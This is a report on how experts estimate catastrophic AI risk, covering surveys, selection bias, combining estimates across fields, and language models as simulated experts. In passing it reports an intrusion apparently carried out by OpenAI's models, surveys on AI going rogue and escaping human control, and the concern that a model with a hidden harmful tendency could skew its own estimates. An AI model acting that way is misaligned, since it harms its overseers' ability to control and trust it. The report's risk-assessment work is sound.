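Saeri and colleagues let participants estimate the severity of a risk only if they considered themselves knowledgeable about it. Each person spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and then assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions.

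On average, participants put the chance that people's use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks turns catastrophic by 2030 at 21 percent without new precautions, and the chance for misalignment at about 17 percent. With precautions, the averages fell to 12 and 9 percent. So those who rated misalignment were nearly as worried as those who rated weapons and cyberattacks, though some participants presumably rated both. The highest figure, 21.5 percent, was for AI that has dangerous capabilities, a category that combines misuse with autonomous AI risk because it covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and malfunctions.

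Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it was that at least one of the 24 risks would turn catastrophic, and they warn readers not to infer it. Eighteen of the risks are at 10 percent or more. If the risks were independent, with 18 at 10 percent and six at 5 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be about 89 percent. But the risks overlap a great deal. For example, a single AI-assisted biological attack could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

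All participants also named the three risks that concerned them most, this time from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27 percent, and concentration of power came second. Both also ranked near the top for severity. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern but only twentieth for severity among the people who knew it best. Participants who knew less about it may have exaggerated the risk, or participants may have cared about something the severity scale didn't measure.

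The national security survey comes closer to showing what specialists say when asked about risks outside their field. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) had a main survey, which covered loss of control and AI catastrophe, and optional sections where experts could answer questions on their own field. The cybersecurity and nuclear sections each had 42 respondents, and the section on chemical and biological weapons had 25.

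In the main survey, 72 percent of respondents ranked adversarial misuse of AI among the top three threats to US national security. A third expected AI to be irreversibly beyond human control within ten years. These answers are compatible because the first ranks threats and the second is a forecast. If respondents had been asked only for the ranking, it would have seemed that hardly anyone in national security took loss of control seriously.

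Of those who answered both questions, 61 percent put the risk of AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept to maintain US leadership in AI. The institute's summaries combine all respondents' answers to the main survey, so they don't show whether nuclear specialists were more worried than cybersecurity specialists.

The sections on particular fields varied in how much they dealt with human attackers. Specialists in chemical and biological weapons mostly discussed people. Seventy percent thought AI already raises the risk of bioweapons development or will do so within two or three years. They disagreed about whether small groups or state programs were the main threat.

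The nuclear specialists worried more about mistakes. When they chose their top three risks, 62 percent included faulty or ambiguous warnings from AI, and the same share included people's tendency to trust a machine when time is short. In written answers, most considered a mistaken nuclear launch a bigger danger than a deliberate attack. Such an accident would be neither misuse nor autonomous AI risk.

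A survey asked cybersecurity specialists whether operators could regain control of an AI system used for cyber operations if it went rogue. Almost half said it depended entirely on how people had built and deployed the system. None were highly confident, 28 percent were somewhat confident, and 26 percent were not confident or thought it might be impossible. The specialists can answer from their knowledge of networks because the question assumes the system has already gone rogue.

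The survey closed on July 15, one day before Hugging Face announced the intrusion that OpenAI's models turned out to have carried out. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the report's lead author, said the summer's incidents would surely have influenced the results.

### How much of the danger experts attribute to AI

Respondents in the 2026 panel estimated the probability of a catastrophe from any cause and of one directly caused by AI. For each respondent, the Forecasting Research Institute divided the AI probability by the overall probability. The median expert attributed about 67 percent of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progresses rapidly by 2030, and roughly 30 percent if it progresses slowly. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work, while in the slow one it is only a capable assistant.

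In the rapid scenario, the medians were 10 percent for a catastrophe from AI and 15 percent for one from any cause. In the slow scenario, the median for AI was 2 percent. If that is 30 percent of the total, the total is about 7 percent. The risk from everything other than AI is then roughly 5 percent in both scenarios, though medians don't strictly divide or subtract like this. The experts seem to have thought either that rapid progress would add a new danger to the old ones, or that AI would make the old dangers worse, in which case they counted the increase as AI risk.

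Respondents' explanations suggest that some did count this way. Those who attributed a large share to AI argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. If a terrorist caused a pandemic with a chatbot's advice, the first group would probably count it as an AI catastrophe, while the second might count it as a biological one. The two groups could report very different shares for AI while expecting the same events.

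The superforecasters gave the smaller events, those with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, a probability of 70 percent, compared with the experts' 62 percent. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and less often from deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Superforecasters are not skeptical of every kind of harm from AI, and their low estimates in 2022 were for events without any close precedent.

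### Knowledge or selection

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that experts in a field gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for most dangers in the tournament. One explanation is that specialists know of dangers that outsiders overlook. Another is that people who already fear pandemics or AI may be more likely to study them and to answer a survey about them.

The first explanation has some support, since the AI experts predicted AI's progress better than the superforecasters did. However, Karger says that participants who were more worried about one danger tended to be more worried about others. A general belief that the world is fragile could explain why someone gives high estimates for both AI catastrophe and nuclear war, while knowledge of AI could explain only the first.

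A simple difference in knowledge also doesn't easily explain why debate failed. If the worried experts had known decisive facts that the skeptics didn't, the skeptics should have learned some of them in eight weeks of discussion. The skeptics could already describe the experts' arguments accurately, which makes it less likely that they lacked knowledge that takes years to acquire, like the skills of an experienced virologist, though this remains possible.

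There is also some doubt about how much the tournament's AI experts knew. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that he "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning". But he had contact with only a small fraction of the participants, and the organizers say that their experts included well-published AI researchers. His impression is still a good reason not to assume that everyone described as an "AI expert" builds AI.

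Selection could change a survey's average a lot even if every participant answers honestly. Suppose a field has 1,000 members. One hundred of them put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent and the other 900 put it at 1 percent, so the average across the field is 2.9 percent. If the more worried members are nine times as likely to answer a survey, they give half of the answers, and the survey's average is 10.5 percent.

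All four studies had some selection of this kind. In the tournament, about 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which devotes much of its effort to preventing catastrophes, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The 2023 follow-up found its worried experts through the same movement and the staff of the study's funder. That was reasonable for a study of disagreement, but it means their 25 percent can't be used as an estimate of what AI experts in general think.

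Saeri and colleagues let people nominate themselves, and they acknowledge that those who did may be unusually concerned. Of the people they tracked who were invited directly or nominated by a colleague, only 20 percent completed the survey. Participants rated severity only for risks in their own area, and Saeri and colleagues suspect that people worry more about those risks. In the national security survey, 93 percent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, funded that survey. Neither fact invalidates the answers, but 111 officials with no previous interest in AI might have answered differently.

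Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute also suggest that estimates depend on which experts are selected. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave a 12 percent chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. In 2026, a different group of experts gave a catastrophe of that size a 10 percent chance if AI progress is rapid and a 2 percent chance if it is slow. The later estimates are lower even though AI advanced much faster in those four years than most forecasters expected. The simplest explanation is that the institute asked different people, although the use of scenarios in 2026 may also have affected the answers.

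An extreme example comes from a Harvard event in March 2026 about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares 89 audience members' estimates of the chance that unrestrained AI development leads to extinction or severe disempowerment. The median was 50 percent before the event, already far above the results of earlier surveys of experts and the public, and 70 percent afterward.

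The change depended on how much people already knew. Of those with little familiarity with the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. In Field's survey of AI researchers, by contrast, a short passage of text barely changed anyone's views. A talk and discussion with an audience that came to hear about extinction may be more persuasive than a written passage. Briefing virologists or nuclear analysts on AI before asking them for a probability is likely to affect their answers, especially if they are new to the subject.

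People who went into AI safety because they were worried may still be right, since they may have looked at the evidence early and judged it correctly. Superforecasters are also a selected group, because they earned the title on short-range questions. Predicting no change did well on the tournament's short-range questions, partly because many of the events were improbable and did not happen. People who succeed at such questions may learn to expect continuity, which would make their forecasts less accurate if AI turned out to be a break with the past.

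The tournament scored long-range forecasts by how well participants guessed other people's answers, which doesn't settle the matter either. Participants who guessed best tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the top fifth gave a median of 3 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12 percent for the whole group, but that top fifth had only five members. The superforecasters' advantage in this scoring came from predicting one another, and many of them had discussed forecasts together for years.

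To separate the effect of specialists' knowledge from the effect of who was selected, researchers would have to draw specialists at random from a whole profession, persuade most of them to answer, and ask all of them about AI as well as their own subject, which none of the four studies did.

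## How assessments from different fields can be combined

Nobody is an expert on every part of an AI catastrophe, so a study's organizers can divide the question into parts, ask each expert only about the part they know, and then multiply the answers.

### One question for three experts

Suppose a government wants to know the chance that, by the end of 2030, an AI system acting on its own causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The system would have to attempt it, have the opportunity, and succeed:

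P(harm) = P(system attempts it) × P(it has the opportunity, given an attempt) × P(it succeeds, given both)

The estimates in this table are invented.

| Factor | Who estimates it | Estimate | Possible range of P(harm) if this expert does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system attempts it | An AI researcher who studies how training shapes behavior | 0.02 | 0 to 0.015 |
| It has the opportunity, given an attempt | A security engineer who knows what the system can reach and who monitors it | 0.3 | 0 to 0.001 |
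| It succeeds, given both | A biosecurity specialist | 0.05 | 0 to 0.006 |

With all three estimates, the risk is 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.0003, or 0.03 percent. If the AI researcher declines to answer, the other two experts can still say that the risk is at most 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, or 1.5 percent, because no probability is higher than 1. That is fifty times the full estimate, but it still gives a government some help in deciding whether to look further. If somebody enters zero for the missing estimate instead, the product becomes zero, however easily the system could find an opportunity and succeed, and a reader who sees only the result can't tell that an expert was missing.

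The chance of an attempt is probably the factor that specialists will most often leave blank, because it is also the hardest to estimate.

The biosecurity specialist has to assume a system that is already trying to cause harm and has found a way to do it. Such a system is probably more capable than average, so a specialist who pictures an ordinary chatbot will underestimate the risk. Murray and colleagues dealt with this in their study of cyberattacks by telling every specialist how capable an AI to assume. Giving experts from different fields the same description keeps them from picturing different systems.

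### Gaps and double counting

The three-factor estimate covers only one route to catastrophe. Getting a total means adding up the estimates for many routes, as the minister with three panels did in an earlier example. A grid of attackers and means shows how little the minister's total of 1.6 percent covered.

| | Pathogens | Cyberattacks | Nuclear weapons | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People using AI | 0.5% | 1% | 0.1% | No estimate |
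| AI acting alone | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |

Suppose the minister now asks a panel of AI researchers about the bottom row, and they answer 0.6 percent, half of it from epidemics. The biosecurity panel then decides it should have included AI acting alone, and raises its estimate from 0.5 to 0.8 percent. The four estimates now add up to 2.5 percent, but the total should be 2.2, because both panels counted the same epidemics. Neither panel made a mistake, but the minister should have assigned each cell of the grid to only one panel.

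Some events, such as a cyberattack that launches a missile, could go in more than one cell. Chin observes that how people categorize catastrophic AI risks seems fairly subjective, so there may be no correct grid, and the panels only need to use the same one.

How an assessor lays out the headings can also affect the estimates. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012), in *Fault Trees*, a reprint of research from 1978, studied how people use diagrams of what could go wrong with a system. People judged a problem more important when the researchers split its branch into two. They barely noticed when the researchers removed branches, and experienced mechanics did little better. A panel that receives a list of AI risks may therefore give too little weight to whatever the list omits, even if it has a line for "other".

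Some routes to harm are missing from a combined assessment because no field is responsible for them. Besides the dangers that AI companies typically test for, Chin lists gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical instability. If people gradually handed over so many decisions to AI that they could no longer take them back, virologists and security engineers would have no pathogen or break-in to investigate.

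*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a workshop with 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance. It concludes that many current estimates may be lower bounds on risk, because assessors can model only a small selection of scenarios. A lower bound can help a government compare two protective measures, but it can't show that an AI system is safe.

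When the risk assessment of a nuclear power plant leaves something out, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) advises the operator either to add it or to show, with deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that it could not matter much. An AI assessor can do the same by replacing a missing factor with 1, which is how the table of three experts got its upper limits. But this works only for omissions that somebody has noticed. For the rest, the NRC relies on safety margins, such as thicker walls, and it is not obvious what the equivalent would be for an AI system.

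### Risks that rise together

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI could contribute to a deadly epidemic and to a long national blackout. Each has a 10 percent chance if AI progress is fast and a 0.1 percent chance if it is slow, and fast and slow progress are equally likely. Each then has a 5.05 percent chance overall. An assessor who treats the two as independent multiplies 5.05 percent by itself and gets a 0.26 percent chance of both.

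The true figure is 0.5 percent, nearly twice as high. If progress is fast, the chance of both is 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent. If progress is slow, it is practically zero, so the average is 0.5 percent.

Assuming independence hardly changes the estimated chance of at least one disaster, which is 9.8 percent with that assumption and 9.6 percent when calculated correctly. The mistake therefore matters most to people who have to prepare for several disasters at once, such as a hospital that may have to treat an epidemic without electricity. It also grows quickly with the number of risks. For five risks like these, the true chance that all of them happen is about 15 times what independence implies.

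The same mistake can affect the three-factor estimate. Suppose the factors are 0.01, 0.2 and 0.02 if progress is slow, and 0.03, 0.4 and 0.08 if it is fast. Their averages are 0.02, 0.3 and 0.05, as in the table, and multiplying those averages gives 0.03 percent. But the risk is 0.004 percent with slow progress and 0.096 percent with fast progress, which averages 0.05 percent. The biosecurity specialist could in principle correct for this by reasoning that a system that has made an attempt and found an opportunity is more likely to exist if progress is fast, but few people can do that in their heads. It is easier to ask every expert for separate estimates for slow and fast progress, multiply within each scenario, and average only at the end. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey used separate scenarios in this way, and its experts attributed a much larger share of catastrophic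 risk to AI in the rapid-progress scenario.

Most current models of AI risk treat their factors as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Estimating every such connection would take a lot of work, because five factors have 10 pairs and ten factors have 45. Using two scenarios takes much less work, but it captures only one common cause, the pace of AI progress. A government that neglects both its hospitals and its power grid would also make the two disasters more likely to happen together.

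### A shortage of experts

Workshop participants thought that meaningful estimates require people who know both AI and the area of risk being assessed. They said such people are even scarcer than ordinary specialists. Jackson and colleagues expect the shortage to ease as more people learn how AI systems work in practice.

Dividing the question among experts makes the shortage of people who know both fields less serious, but somebody still has to write the questions. A virologist can't judge whether "an advanced AI system" could get a virus made without knowing what the system can do, what it can access and how long it can work without help. Somebody also has to check that the experts had the same system in mind. Giving these two tasks to the few people who know both fields is probably a better use of their time than asking them for every estimate.

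Expert elicitation is also slow and expensive. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round study typically takes three to four months, and that each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. One risk assessment of five American nuclear plants took several hundred experts and several years. Nuclear plants change little in that time, but an AI company may replace its best model before a panel finishes discussing it. To save effort, Murray and colleagues didn't ask their specialists about steps that attackers already completed at least 85 percent of the time, since AI could add little to that success rate.

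Superforecasters are one possible substitute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they matched the specialists on short-range questions in the 2022 tournament, and that both groups did much better than educated members of the public. Some workshop participants doubted that this would hold for highly technical questions, such as how much a given AI would help with one step of a cyberattack. The best evidence against that doubt is Active Site's laboratory trial, where superforecasters' predictions were closer to the result than virologists' were, but it was a single trial with few successes.

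Superforecasters could also work alongside specialists. Murray and colleagues had superforecasters lead the discussion between the two rounds of estimates. Someone who is used to asking about base rates might notice when a specialist has ignored one.

### Language models as substitute experts

A cheaper but more controversial alternative is to have a language model simulate the experts, as Murray and colleagues did for most of their scenarios. Lorenz and Fritz gave a model five roles, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, and had these simulated experts make and revise estimates in the usual rounds.

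Nobody can check an estimate of a catastrophe, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the method on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a set of hacking exercises and asked the simulated experts to estimate it from the other agents' scores. The estimates by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for averaging the other agents' scores. Across three sets of exercises, the correlation between estimates and true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98.

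This shows that the models can make good use of evidence, but not that they can assess an attack. Estimating a known agent's score is much easier than estimating how often criminals would succeed with its help. Most of the accuracy came from telling the models which agents they were judging. In one set, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than all the others. This matters because risk assessors usually have to judge the next, more capable AI.

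The models also resembled human experts on some questions. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study of how much AI would help people develop malware, GPT-5.1 differed from one human panel by an average of 5 percentage points, while the study's two human panels differed from each other by about 17. In Murray and colleagues' study, the simulated specialists' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human specialists' estimates. But the simulated specialists gave lower estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, and these differences compound when an assessor multiplies the estimates together. The human specialists' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high.

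Other comparisons also suggest that simulated experts are cautious about predicting harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes tests in which they agreed closely with only one of two human groups. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models consistently rated cybersecurity risks lower than human respondents did. An assessor can't necessarily correct for this by raising every simulated estimate.

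Models make the opposite mistake on other questions. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested them on things that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly reverse, such as epidemics. For American measles outbreaks from 1928 to 1962, more capable models made better forecasts two weeks ahead but worse ones twenty weeks ahead, because they expected the growth to continue and set the upper end of their ranges too high. Knowing the subject did not reliably help. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, it mentioned that a currency reform could end the inflation, then gave central forecasts about seven million times too high. The number of AI-assisted attacks could follow a similar pattern, growing rapidly until a new defense stops them.

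Merrill and colleagues found that scoring only yes-or-no forecasts hides this weakness, which is a reason for caution about the best-known evidence in favor of AI forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on a test of mostly short-range questions. The institute planned to add questions that ask for a range of values. Good Judgment, a company that works with many superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024, a limitation the institute also acknowledges. On the forecasting site Metaculus, AI systems still did worse than the best human forecasters, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

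Five simulated experts also should not be counted as five people. Lorenz and Fritz found that initial estimates differed by only 2.4 percentage points on average between roles played by the same model, compared with 4.8 points between two models playing the same role. After the simulated experts saw a summary of one another's answers, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models barely changed. An assessor who wants a second opinion should therefore use another company's model, and should not treat agreement among the roles as a sign of certainty.

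Jackson and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which they call epistemic circularity. The models that produce the estimates are built much like the models being assessed. The objection is strongest for estimates of the chance that an AI system would attempt harm. If a model had a hidden harmful tendency, its estimate of how common such tendencies are would be worth very little. The objection is weaker for estimates of the chance that a virus spreads, where there is no obvious reason to expect a misleading estimate and a virologist can check the model's reasoning.

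For now, simulated experts are probably most useful for testing questions before human experts spend months answering them. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated one study with simulated experts, the panel gave oddly low estimates of how much ransomware victims would pay. The written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had included victims who paid nothing in their averages, because the question was ambiguous. Rewording the question and running the panel again cost far less than calling back a human panel would have, and it brought the answers much closer to those of the human experts.

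### What a limited assessment should state

An assessment that covers only one field is still useful if other people can see where it fits. The NRC's guidance distinguishes several reasons why a risk may be missing from an assessment. The analysts may have known about the risk but had no method for estimating it, chosen not to include it, or believed it was negligible. It is also possible that nobody thought of it. Analysts cannot list risks that nobody has thought of, but for each risk they knowingly left out, they can say which of the other reasons applies.

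The biosecurity panel discussed at the start of this report estimated a 2 percent chance of a deadly terrorist attack by the end of 2030. The panel could describe its scope in a few lines.

| What to state | Invented example | Why others need it |
|---|---|---|
| The actors covered | Terrorist groups without the support of a state | Another panel can assess states, lone attackers and AI acting alone without counting anything twice |
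| The AI capabilities assumed | Models that can correct a trained biologist's mistakes but cannot run a laboratory | Readers can tell when new models have made the estimate out of date |
| The routes left out | Laboratory accidents, toxins, and pathogens released by an AI system acting alone | Whoever adds up the total can see the gaps |
| What each omission means | Toxins: judged small, below 0.1 percent. Accidents and AI acting alone: not assessed | Nobody mistakes a missing estimate for a zero |

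Assumptions about what AI can do will probably go out of date first. Some specialists expected AI to match top virologists on a written test after 2030, but a model could already do so in 2025. Jackson and colleagues recommend that assessors record the evidence behind each assumption and revise the estimate when important evidence changes, for instance when a company releases a much more capable model, instead of waiting for a fixed date.

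When a panel marks a risk "judged small", it should give a number and a reason. If it writes that toxins add less than 0.1 percent because they do not spread from person to person, a chemist can check the argument, and the minister can add 0.1 percent to the total as an upper limit. If the panel marks a risk "not assessed", the minister has no number to add but knows that somebody still has to ask an AI researcher.
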